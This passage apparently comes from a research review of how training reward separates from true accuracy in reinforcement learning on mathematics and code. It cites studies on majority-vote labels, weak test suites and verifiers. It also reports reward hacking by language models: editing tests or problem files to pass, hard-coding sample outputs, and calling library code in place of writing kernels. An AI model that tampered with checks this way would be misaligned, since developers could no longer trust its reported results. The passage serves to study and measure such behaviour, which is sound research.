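Training on majority answers works surprisingly well, given how many of those answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the combined effect of all the problems in a batch, which update the same weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. Wrong labels do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions, because those pushes largely cancel while the pushes from correct labels add up.

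They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base with 256 problems per step. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The team estimated that the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those problems. Of 66 hard test problems outside the training set where the majority was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

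In the run that used majority answers as labels, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems grew from 9 points to 15. In a second run on the same problems, with the true answers as labels, the score against majority answers stayed 9 to 10 points above accuracy. Both scores were computed on the same rollouts, so the 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in grading.

After 20 steps, accuracy on single responses to the MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 23.7 points in training with majority answers and by 26.2 points in training with true ones, so a held-out curve of ordinary accuracy would barely have shown the difference. The gap was larger for the most common answer among 64 responses, which was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training with majority answers, and 84.5% after training with true ones. Training with majority answers mostly made the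 model give its most common answer more consistently, and did less to change which answer that was.

These runs were too short to show much about collapse. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors across nine steps and found that they had begun to add up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They did not analyse the period after step 15, when the model's output became much more random. Step counts are a poor way to compare the two studies. Twenty steps of 256 problems cover 5,120 problems, not far below the 6,400 that Shafayat's model had seen after 400 steps, but with far fewer weight updates.

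### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. The simplest was to hold out 1% of the problems with their true answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. This worked well because accuracy on the different test sets peaked at almost the same step. A second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse through three passes over the data. The team could pick these problems without knowing any true answers, by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed with each other most often.

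The third was to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed. Giving the same answer to every problem then earns almost no reward, because the labels no longer change with the model. Training was stable and reached about the same accuracy as the original method. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced much less of the update that true answers would have produced. The two findings are compatible if fixed labels slow progress at each step but allow training to continue for longer, though neither study tested this directly.

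Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority answers were much less dependable across a wider range of models. With 1,024 training problems, only the Qwen2.5-Math models improved, and these had extra training on mathematical text. A general-purpose Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output. Rewarding models for confidence in their own answers led to collapse in every setting.

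### Training on wrong reference answers

Fixing the majority answers in advance turns them into ordinary reference answers, some of which are wrong. Rahman and colleagues studied that situation with known amounts of error. They replaced the reference answers to a chosen share of 2,048 problems with the model's most common wrong answer to each. On those problems, the grader rejected the correct answer and rewarded a wrong one that the model already tended to give.

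Held-out accuracy in most settings stayed close to the result with correct labels when up to 30% of the labels were corrupted. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science still improved with 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did noticeably worse once half were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

For most models, training reward was lower throughout the run when more of the labels were wrong, but for Llama on mathematics, the reward curves were almost the same whether none or most of the labels were wrong.

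Suppose 70% of the labels are wrong. A model that solves every problem correctly earns a reward of 0.30, so the grader gap is −70 points. A model that has memorised every label earns 1.00 but is right on only 30% of the problems, so the gap is +70 points. Qwen's lower rewards with corrupted labels are therefore what we would expect if it kept giving correct answers that were marked wrong. Llama's unchanged rewards suggest that it learned the labels it was given, right or wrong, which is how Rahman and colleagues interpret them.

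Accuracy on benchmarks with their own, correct answers revealed the problem here. A second grader with the same corrupted reference answers would have shown no gap. But benchmark accuracy is also affected by ordinary memorisation of correct labels, to which Llama was prone as well, so it does not show by itself how much of the shortfall came from rewarding wrong answers.

Repeated exposure probably made the wrong labels more harmful. With 64 problems in a batch, a run goes through all 2,048 problems every 32 steps. Wilson and colleagues expect labelling errors to matter more when a model revisits the same problems, because the small effect of each wrong label can accumulate.

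The contrast between Qwen and Llama seems to come from how the models were trained before reinforcement learning, not from their designs. Rahman and colleagues further pretrained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with full reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's results on held-out problems, even when 70% of the labels were corrupted or when the reward came from majority answers. Fine-tuning on the reasoning without the extra pretraining was not enough to make the model robust to corrupted labels.

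Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. This tolerance should not reassure developers who use other models, and it makes a rising held-out score for Qwen weak evidence that the grader is sound. Nearly all the mathematics runs described here used Qwen models, the main exception being the Llama runs.

### Sudden and gradual separation

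The runs differ in what caused the wrong rewards, how quickly the reward and accuracy separated, and what happened to accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | How the reward and accuracy separated | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with reference answers (Huang and colleagues) | They stayed close | Rose |
| Rules and untuned model (Huang and colleagues) | They stayed close | Rose |
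| Rules and fine-tuned model (Huang and colleagues) | Suddenly, at about 450 iterations | Rose, then fell |
| Answer hidden in the prompt (Wang and colleagues) | Mostly within 20 steps | Stalled on the plot, fell on the stricter test |
| Majority answer, DAPO (Shafayat and colleagues) | Suddenly, after 400 to 600 steps | Rose, then fell |
| Majority answer, 20 steps (Wilson and colleagues) | Slowly, from 9 points to 15 | Rose, but less than with true answers |
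| At least half the labels wrong, Llama on mathematics (Rahman and colleagues) | No visible sign in the reward | Lower than with correct labels |

Only rule-based checking against correct reference answers showed no sign of rewarding wrong work, although it lowered the accuracy of Huang's model by a few points because it rejected correct answers. Using a language model as a grader did not by itself cause failure, since a fine-tuned copy of one small model failed but the original did not.

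In both sudden failures, the model had found a response that earned reward on almost any problem. In one case it was a stray symbol or gibberish, and in the other it was a standard answer. Copying the hidden answer also worked on every problem, and it became the dominant behavior within 20 steps. Wrong labels on individual problems offer no such shortcut because the model has to learn each one separately, which may be why runs with wrong labels showed a slow drift or only a smaller gain.

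A measurement by Wilson and colleagues supports this explanation. They reversed some of the rewards for one set of responses and compared the resulting update with the one that correct rewards would give, where a score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged, with a score of 1.01 (the estimate can slightly exceed 1). Reversing 20% by a rule applied to every problem, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, reduced the score to 0.29. Reversing 31% by the same rule reduced it to −0.13, meaning the update had begun to push the model away from correct answers.

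## What has independent grading shown in coding runs?

In mathematics, the sudden collapses came from one trick that worked on almost any problem, while wrong labels on individual problems did less harm. Both situations can arise in programming. A thin test suite accepts different wrong programs on different exercises, while a test file that the model can edit lets it pass every exercise with the same trick. Researchers have scored the same rollouts for reward and for correctness in both situations, and the results differed greatly between the two.

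### Weak tests inflated the reward

Zhang trained pairs of models that differed only in which tests decided the reward. In each pair, one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code model, was rewarded for passing the original tests for the 250 MBPP exercises, and the other for passing the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. In each of the five pairs, both copies trained for 400 GRPO steps with the same random seed. Zhang used the extra tests to score both copies on held-out problems. Zhang wrote down the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before the runs, and later repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

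With the first model, the weak tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 points, from 50.4% when the extra tests decided it to about 58.8% with the original tests. But only 50.0% of the rollouts in the weak-test runs passed both suites, a grader gap of 8.8 points. So the two copies wrote programs of about the same quality on the training problems, and nearly all the additional reward came from more lenient grading.

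The gap consists of the 2,821 disputed programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang's review confirmed that about 48% of them were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the disputed programs cluster on a few exercises. At the central estimate, about 4 points of the reward went to programs with real bugs.

On 292 held-out problems, the copies trained with the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead of those trained without them. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss of less than 1.5 points as negligible, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the reward but did not measurably harm held-out performance.

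Training, however, improved both copies by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, the HumanEval exercises with a larger test suite, so there was little improvement to lose. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement, and a loss within the 1.5-point margin could have removed most of it. Weak tests could reduce accuracy by more in a run that gains 20 or 40 points.

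### Why the wrong programs did not spread

According to Moya and colleagues' theory, wrong answers can come to dominate under a grader like this. In these runs, the disputed programs made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. A pooled share can hide changes within exercises, so Zhang repeated the analysis with only the confirmed errors and compared each exercise with itself over training. For all three models, the data were compatible with the share of confirmed errors growing by at most about 1 percentage point over the whole run, from about 7%.

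Zhang considers two explanations for the wrong programs that earned reward. In *learned exploitation*, training teaches the model to write such programs because they earn reward. In *selection*, the model already wrote them before training, and the weak tests accept them. To tell the two apart, Zhang chose 11 cases where a characteristic wrong output had kept earning reward, and sampled new programs from the models as they were before training. In 9 of the 11 cases, among the samples that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the same wrong output was at least as common as after training. The largest of these cases contained 55 confirmed errors, and no two of the programs were identical, so the model was not repeating one successful program. These results favour selection, as does a search for deliberate cheating that found no signs of it.

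Training reinforced the model's errors to some extent. In 12% of the groups where at least one rollout earned reward, every rewarded program was disputed, so training reinforced only disputed programs in those groups.

That pressure may have had no visible effect because the wrong programs were genuine attempts at the exercises and closely resembled correct ones. Under Moya's formula, reinforcing either kind of program would then change the weights in nearly the same way, so little would push up the share of wrong ones. The model also saw each exercise only about three times, since the counts in Zhang's paper imply 6,400 rollouts per run, or 800 groups of eight. That gave it little opportunity to learn a particular wrong program, and learning one would not help with the next exercise.

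A later experiment doubled the training length to 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models, with three seeds each and the same 250 exercises as before. The share of groups in which only disputed programs earned reward did not grow. The evidence for this is good for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama result was noisier, and the test would have missed a four-point rise over the run about 63% of the time. Zhang makes no claims about models above 1.5 billion parameters, longer training or longer programs.

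### Finding the weak tests before training

The disputed programs were predictable from the untrained model's output. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from that model and defined an exercise's *leakiness* as the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Ranking the exercises by leakiness closely matched ranking them by their share of disputed programs during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. Adjusting for exercise difficulty only reduced the correlation to 0.79. On the 77 exercises where the audit had found a leak, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the others.

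| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and disputed share in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Disputed share on leaky exercises minus share on others | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Disputed programs confirmed as wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Change in disputed share over 400 steps | None detected | Small fall | None detected |
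| Held-out advantage of extra-test training on leaky exercises | +1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but uncertain |

Zhang reviewed Llama's programs less thoroughly, and 9.3% of Llama's failures were not valid code, so its high share of confirmed errors does not mean that weak tests harmed it most. The last row is also weak evidence, because five exercises account for 60% of the Qwen advantage and the DeepSeek result is in the opposite direction.

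An audit like this takes little compute, since it needs one round of sampling and no training, but it does need the stricter tests. It can show which repairs would help most. Fixing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the disputed programs, although for some of those exercises the extra tests are the ones that need fixing. The audit is less reliable for ruling out problems in a single exercise. Training rollouts later revealed disputed programs on 74 exercises that had looked clean in the audit, where 16 samples were too few to catch them.

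The audit probably predicted so well in part because training changed the models so little. It measures the errors a model makes before training, so it would miss a way of cheating that the model learns later.

Zhang also tested whether a stronger language model could spot the errors by reading the code without running it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program above one confirmed to be wrong about 90% of the time for the two small models tested, but only 62% of the time for programs it had written itself, where guessing would give 50%. For a second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, accuracy was 79% on the small models' programs and 64% on its own. Each judge did about as poorly on the other's programs as on its own, so the drop is more likely due to stronger models making subtler mistakes than to judges favouring their own work. Zhang presents the test as exploratory, since it used two judges and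 one benchmark, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy on a weak model's programs poorly predicts its accuracy on a strong model's.

### One trick for every problem

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to study the opposite case, in which one form of cheating works on every problem. The task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model receives one file that states the problem and another that tests the answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can pass the test by finding a correct expression or by changing the problem or the test. The training grader runs the returned files to compute the reward. A separate check, which does not affect the reward, compares the expression with the original numbers and target, so each rollout also gets an exact score for correctness.

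The team trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, six of them got better at the puzzles without learning to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and their true scores levelled off as the cheating began. After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated on about 60% of problems.

Many developers first fine-tune a model on solutions from a stronger one. The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned tests. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated by altering the test, which it sometimes did when it could not find an answer. The filter could not remove these solutions because it used the same flawed check as the reward.

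The six honest models then went through this fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. They began the second stage with almost no cheating, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during it, and their true scores fell. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. An audit of the two worst models before reinforcement learning would have found almost no cheating, because they began to cheat often only once it was rewarded.

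When the team removed the cheating solutions and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the true score reached about 78%. Fewer than 200 cheating examples among more than 15,000 had been enough to cause the earlier cheating. They also influenced how the model cheated. After fine-tuning on them, it almost always altered the test, as the examples did, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, altered the problem.

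In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and set the share of cheating solutions at 5%, 10% or 20%. Larger shares made three small models start cheating sooner. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at around 19% with the smallest share, well below the 60% it reached without fine-tuning. The other 95% of the examples may have limited its cheating by teaching it to solve the puzzles.

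Errors spread in Countdown-Code but not in MBPP, possibly because altering a test works equally well on every Countdown puzzle. Each rewarded instance then makes the behaviour more likely on all of them. Another possible reason is that altering a test has little in common with finding the right expression, so training can favour one over the other. But the Countdown models were also larger and could see and edit the tests, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

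Sampling settings also affected the measured cheating rate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose the most likely next token and on 85% at a temperature of 1.0.

### When the gap closes but accuracy falls

Khalifa and colleagues tried several ways to stop Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from cheating after it had seen the bad examples, including adding a warning to the prompt and reducing the reward for cheating by 25%, 50% or 75%. Reducing the reward requires detecting cheating, which in this environment only means checking whether the model has altered the files. Both methods brought cheating below 20%. A strict warning drove the true score to zero and a milder one left it near 40%, but the score recovered and kept improving in the runs with reduced rewards.

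A developer who tracked only the gap between the training reward and the independent score would have considered the strict warning a success, because a model that neither cheats nor solves anything scores zero on both. The plot therefore has to show the independent score as well as the gap.

With a third method, *inoculation prompting*, the gap can instead overstate how much the model will cheat in use. During training, the prompt tells the model about the loophole and how to use it. The developer removes that instruction before testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. The grader gap in the training rollouts would therefore be very large even though the model behaves well on ordinary prompts. To find out how the model will behave in use, a developer has to grade its responses to the prompts it will receive there.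 With this method, the true score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

### Does cheating carry over to other problems?

Khalifa and colleagues trained three models on Countdown-Code, then tested them on HumanEval. Each prompt included up to three tests and hid the rest. The team then checked for hard-coded answers using the same language model it uses to tell cheating from ordinary bugs. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

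The models had learned in training to tamper with a test or a problem statement, but on HumanEval they copied test answers. The team concludes that training taught them a general tendency to exploit the reward. That is plausible, but the HumanEval prompts used the same two-file format and also told the model that only passing the test would earn a reward. The results therefore show transfer to new problems in a familiar setting, and are weaker evidence about ordinary coding requests. The cheating rates are also percentages of the programs that passed the visible tests, so they would rise if a model wrote fewer honest solutions. Reducing the reward for cheating in the original training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which is still five times its rate before training.

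*X-Coder* trained its models on competitive programming problems with no deliberate loophole. The reward depended on the share of tests passed, so an incorrect program could still earn some reward. The team read 700 of a trained model's answers to 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found 60 with a hacking pattern. In 56 of these, the model had hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and in the other 4 it gave a constant or similarly trivial answer. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the exception also contained a correct general solution.

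These programs therefore added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score. They may still have earned small partial rewards during training by matching a few sample cases, but the inspection cannot show this because it covered benchmark answers, not training rollouts. It also covered only the model after reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether training made the habit more common. The sample may also be unusual, since 566 of the 700 answers (81%) passed, while the two main models in *X-Coder* average 56% and 63% on the same benchmark.

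### Rewards for faster code

Some coding tasks reward speed as well as correctness. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task came with a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model had to write a faster one. The reward was 0 for an incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus the speed relative to the PyTorch version for a correct one, so a correct kernel that ran twice as fast received 2.3.

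This reward can rise because more kernels are correct or because the correct ones are faster. A developer therefore cannot subtract an accuracy from it to get a grader gap, as they could with an acceptance rate. Separate plots of correctness and speed, both measured by a stricter grader, would be easier to interpret.

In the team's early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often called the PyTorch version instead of writing a kernel. The team attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks. If a model cannot write a correct kernel, the only rollouts that earn a reward may be those that cheat, and GRPO reinforces a lone rewarded rollout especially strongly, as in the auditing experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues.

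Switching to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, helped, but on tasks that combined several operations, it still rewrote only the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any response that still used PyTorch's own functions for the calculation. They found these problems by studying the model's failures and fixed the training grader accordingly.

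On 100 tasks outside the training set, the final model had 16 attempts per task, with eight rounds of revision in each. It produced at least one correct kernel on 82% of tasks, up from 56% for QwQ-32B. Its fastest correct kernel for each task averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, up from 0.53, with failures counted as zero. A typical attempt did much worse, producing a correct kernel 46% of the time and averaging 0.40 times PyTorch's speed.

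The evaluation used the same kinds of checks as the training reward, so it cannot rule out remaining loopholes. For example, every task fixes the input size, and the team notes that the measured speeds hold only for those sizes. An independent grader could time the same kernels on other sizes.

The team also found an early warning that the model's writing would break down, which is a different failure from cheating. QwQ-32B normally began its reasoning with "Okay" followed by a comma, but during training it started to use odd variations. These became more common around step 48, and nonsensical output appeared about 15 steps later. Detecting this warning didn't require a second grader.

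### What have laboratories published?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, includes a plot in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. The reward came from a learned model of helpfulness rather than from tests, so the plot does not show a test suite failing. DeepSeek had trained that reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that did not require reasoning, using its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to judge which answer was better.

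DeepSeek describes the result as reward hacking, and it resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. However, the two curves measure different abilities. Codeforces performance could have fallen because the model was exploiting the helpfulness score, or because training on general conversation weakened its programming somewhat while its conversation really did improve. A trusted grader would need to score the conversational answers to distinguish between these explanations.

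For mathematics and code, DeepSeek based rewards on fixed rules and test cases because it had found that learned reward models were vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. *DeepSeek-R1* plots held-out accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with rule-based rewards alone, whose score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A second plot shows response length, not training reward, and neither plot compares a test-suite reward with a stricter check of the same programs.

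Such comparisons are hard to obtain from frontier laboratories partly because, according to Khalifa and colleagues, the true score in the laboratories' training environments is expensive, often depends on judgement, and requires access to private infrastructure. The team cites reports of models tampering with tests in production training, including work on Anthropic's Claude models. These reports establish that tampering occurs, but estimating how much of the reward it accounts for requires both the training reward and the true score for the same rollouts throughout a run. Among the coding runs discussed here, only the experiments on MBPP and Countdown-Code recorded both. Their largest models had 8 billion parameters, and they did not directly measure the grader gap in a frontier laboratory's production run.

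## When do the curves separate without any wrong answer being rewarded?

Training reward can diverge from held-out accuracy even if the training grader never accepts a wrong answer. The model may learn solutions that work only on its training problems, or a developer may measure the two curves differently. These two causes need not change the grader gap, R − S, so they usually appear in the rest of the total gap, S − H. The training grader may also stop rejecting correct answers, which raises R − S.

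### Overfitting to the training problems

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training system for which the DAPO problem set was built. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model until it scored 50% on the 2024 AIME problems. In most of their experiments the reward rose steadily, but they found that the final training reward "often exhibits little correlation" with validation accuracy, which they interpret as overfitting. Grading errors are an unlikely cause, because the team had rewritten the problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, they changed a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 to ask for the sum of 11, 2 and 6, which is 19.

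The remark comes without a correlation coefficient or a plot of reward against accuracy, and it compares the end points of different experiments. Some of those experiments used different rewards, and a run with a penalty for long answers gets a lower reward than one without it, even if both models solve the same problems. Overfitting is plausible, but a weak correlation across such runs does not establish it.

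Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, offer more direct evidence. The change that training makes to a weight matrix is equal to a sum of very simple matrices, each of rank 1, which can be ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Every ten steps, the team kept only the first and largest term, added it to the original weights, and continued training from there. They compared this with ordinary GRPO on number puzzles like those in Countdown-Code. With both a Qwen and a Llama model, ordinary GRPO earned a much higher training reward but scored only marginally better on the test set. The team concludes that the discarded terms mostly raise the reward on the training problems.

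The curves fit that conclusion, but the discarded terms might instead make the model more consistent, so that it more often samples an answer it could already find. That would raise the average reward of random rollouts more than it would raise a test score based on less random answers. Scoring both models on both sets of problems with the same sampling settings would distinguish the two explanations. Ordinary GRPO still scored slightly higher on the test set, so any overfitting had not made the model worse. The team does not recommend its method as a remedy, because models that kept only the largest term did worse on safety and general knowledge.

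A third result looks the most damaging to training reward as a guide to accuracy, but it is the weakest evidence of overfitting. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing training problems. The correlation between training reward and downstream accuracy was −0.18 across runs and +0.03 across the averages for the seven selection methods. One method chose problems that barely activated 46 attention heads (components of the model) that seem to matter for reasoning. Its runs ended with a reward of 0.265 but had the best average scores on GSM8K and Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems. Runs on a curated set of competition problems reached a reward of 0.775 but did slightly worse on AIME than runs on randomly chosen problems.

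Memorisation cannot explain this, since a typical run had seen only 58% of its problems, each of them once, when it ended. The runs trained on different problems, and a model earns less reward on harder ones however much it learns. The accuracies were also close together. The best method beat random selection by 2.0 points on GSM8K, while its own five runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A correlation based on such small differences would be weak in any case. Chen and colleagues' advice against choosing training data by the reward it produces follows from their results, but those results do not show that a rising reward within one run is uninformative.

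### Programs that pass a formal verifier

A program verifier leaves less room for wrong programs to pass than a test suite does. It tries to prove that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, on every possible input. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it compiled but did not pass, and 0 otherwise. Tan scored 265 validation problems the same way.

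| | Before training | Step 430 (11.3 passes over the data) | Step 500 (13.2 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | – | 0.595 | 0.752 |
| Validation reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Difference | – | 1 point | 21 points |

Both rows use the training grader, so the difference between them comes from the change of problems or from noise. Tan attributes it to overfitting, which is plausible after 13 passes over 618 problems. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because a training batch contained only 16 problems. If 0.752 is the average of one batch, its standard error could be as large as 11 points. The 4-point fall in validation reward is even weaker evidence, because it is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single validation score, about 3 points. Luck also probably inflated the earlier score, which is the best of roughly 100 evaluations.

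The verifier accepted some wrong programs. Tan read the model's answers to five validation problems and found that some specifications were very weak. One required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0 for every input. The proof was valid but the program was useless, so this is the usual kind of accepted error, except that the flaw is in the specification rather than the tests. In another problem, the specification included a function that computed the required area, and the model called it. That program gives the right answer, so it would not add to the grader gap, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can write the algorithm.

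Weak specifications appeared in the validation problems too, so they probably raised both curves. They would widen the gap between them only if the model exploited weak specifications more often on the training problems. A developer could check this by running the verified programs on the original problems' ordinary test cases, which would catch the program that always returns 0.

Tan instead used ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 to remove the weak specifications, then trained again on a wider collection of tasks. This time the curves did not separate: validation reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097, while training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090 over the same 30 steps. This does not show that weak specifications caused the first separation, because the second run stopped after about seven passes, and the first run's curves were still together after eleven.

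Because compiling earns 0.1, the average reward also doesn't determine the pass rate. If a share V of programs passes the verifier and all the others compile, the average reward is V + 0.1(1 − V). If none of the others compile, it is V. An average reward of 0.539 therefore means that between 48.8% and 53.9% of programs passed. An average of 0.097 could mean that 9.7% passed and no others compiled, or that none passed and 97% compiled. Tan reports a verified pass rate of 9.7%, which is the upper limit.

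*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting the share of fully verified programs separately. Its reward gives much more partial credit. A verifier breaks a specification into proof obligations, such as showing that an array index stays in bounds, and an unfinished program earns the weighted fraction of its obligations that are proved. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2. If a model went from proving 30% of its obligations to proving 80% without finishing any more programs, its average score would rise by 0.5.

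For a 35-billion-parameter model writing Dafny code and proofs, the verified share of held-out tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The growth in reward therefore did not come just from half-finished proofs. An otherwise identical run that rewarded only complete proofs reached 71.0%. The 93.5% somewhat overstates what the trained model achieves alone, because it comes from the best checkpoint and includes help from a second model that fills in missing proof steps. Without that help, the figure was 88.7%.

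Ma and colleagues also check that a model has not altered the specification or told the verifier to assume what it should prove. These checks close two obvious loopholes, but an unaltered specification can still be too weak. In another experiment, the model had to fix a real software issue and write a small verified program describing the required behaviour. Before this stage of training, 76.1% of the held-out programs passed the verifier but only 59.6% of the fixes passed the project's tests, so passing the verifier evidently did not guarantee a working fix.

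In the same experiment, results on training and held-out problems clearly separated. The share of issues resolved rose from 52.7% to 82.4% in training and from 59.6% to 72.5% on held-out issues, so it rose about 17 points more in training. Project tests determined both figures. Many held-out issues came from repositories absent from training, so a likely cause is that the model learned the habits of particular projects. But the held-out issues come from SWE-bench Verified, where Rajan found tests that passed wrong patches. Without regrading, a developer could not rule out that the model had also learned where the training tests were weak.

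### Curves that measure different things

GRPO compares rollouts of the same problem, so training needs random sampling to make them differ. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 60% of random samples and also finds it under greedy decoding. If training raises the 60% to 90%, the average reward on that problem rises by 30 points while the greedy score stays at 100%. Training reward can therefore rise relative to greedy accuracy even if the decoding settings never change.

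A small GSM8K experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gives an idea of how far the curves might separate. It used one random seed, 100 training problems and 50 test problems, so its rankings of methods are tentative. With a grader that reads the last number in the response, the untrained model scored about 44% under greedy decoding and 26.5% under random sampling. After training with that grader as the reward, the sampled score was 6 points higher. But under greedy decoding with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy was 46% before training and 32% after.

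The number of samples matters only if the developer combines them differently. An average over eight samples estimates the same success rate as a score from one sample, with less noise, but success in at least one of several attempts is a different quantity. Tan also trained a larger model that could revise a failed Dafny program up to three times. By the end, about 10% of its individual attempts on validation problems passed the verifier, while 31% of problems ended with a verified program. Revision rarely succeeded, and 87 of the 90 successes in the logged validation attempts came on the first try. A solved problem therefore usually added one attempt to the count, while an unsolved one added four, which is enough to turn 31% into 10%.

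Length penalties can change the reward without changing accuracy. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5. If the model learns to give the same answer within 16,384 tokens, its reward doubles but its accuracy doesn't change. Using a different length limit at evaluation also separates the curves, because it cuts off a different share of answers.

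The mix of problems behind the training curve may also change. Yu and colleagues drop every problem on which the sampled rollouts are all correct or all wrong, since GRPO learns nothing from these problems. A model that always solves half its training problems and solves the others half the time is right 75% of the time, but its average after this filtering is about 50%. If it later always solves 80% of the problems and still solves the rest half the time, it is right 90% of the time. The filtered average is still about 50%, so the reward would look flat while the model improved. If a training schedule brings in easier problems later on, the reward rises without any improvement.

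Finally, a grader can reject correct answers. In the small GSM8K experiment, one grader accepted an answer only if the model had put it between two specified tags. In a sample of 500 responses, it accepted 44 of the 140 correct answers. When training used this grader for the reward, held-out accuracy as measured by the same grader rose from 10% to 27%, and the share of responses with the tags rose from 42% to 89%. Accuracy measured by the last number in each response rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, so most of the apparent progress came from learning to use the tags.

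False negatives can be just as common in the evaluation. When Huang and colleagues evaluated the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva Math, GPT-4o scored it about 13 points higher than the rule-based checker did. A developer who trained with a flexible grader and evaluated with rules could start with a gap of that size. Subtracting the initial gap would not entirely remove the problem, because the number of false negatives changed during training. Compared with GPT-4o, the rule-based checker understated the improvement by about 3 points for the model trained with rules alone, and overstated it by about 4 points for the model trained with rules plus the untuned grader.

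### Finding the cause of a gap

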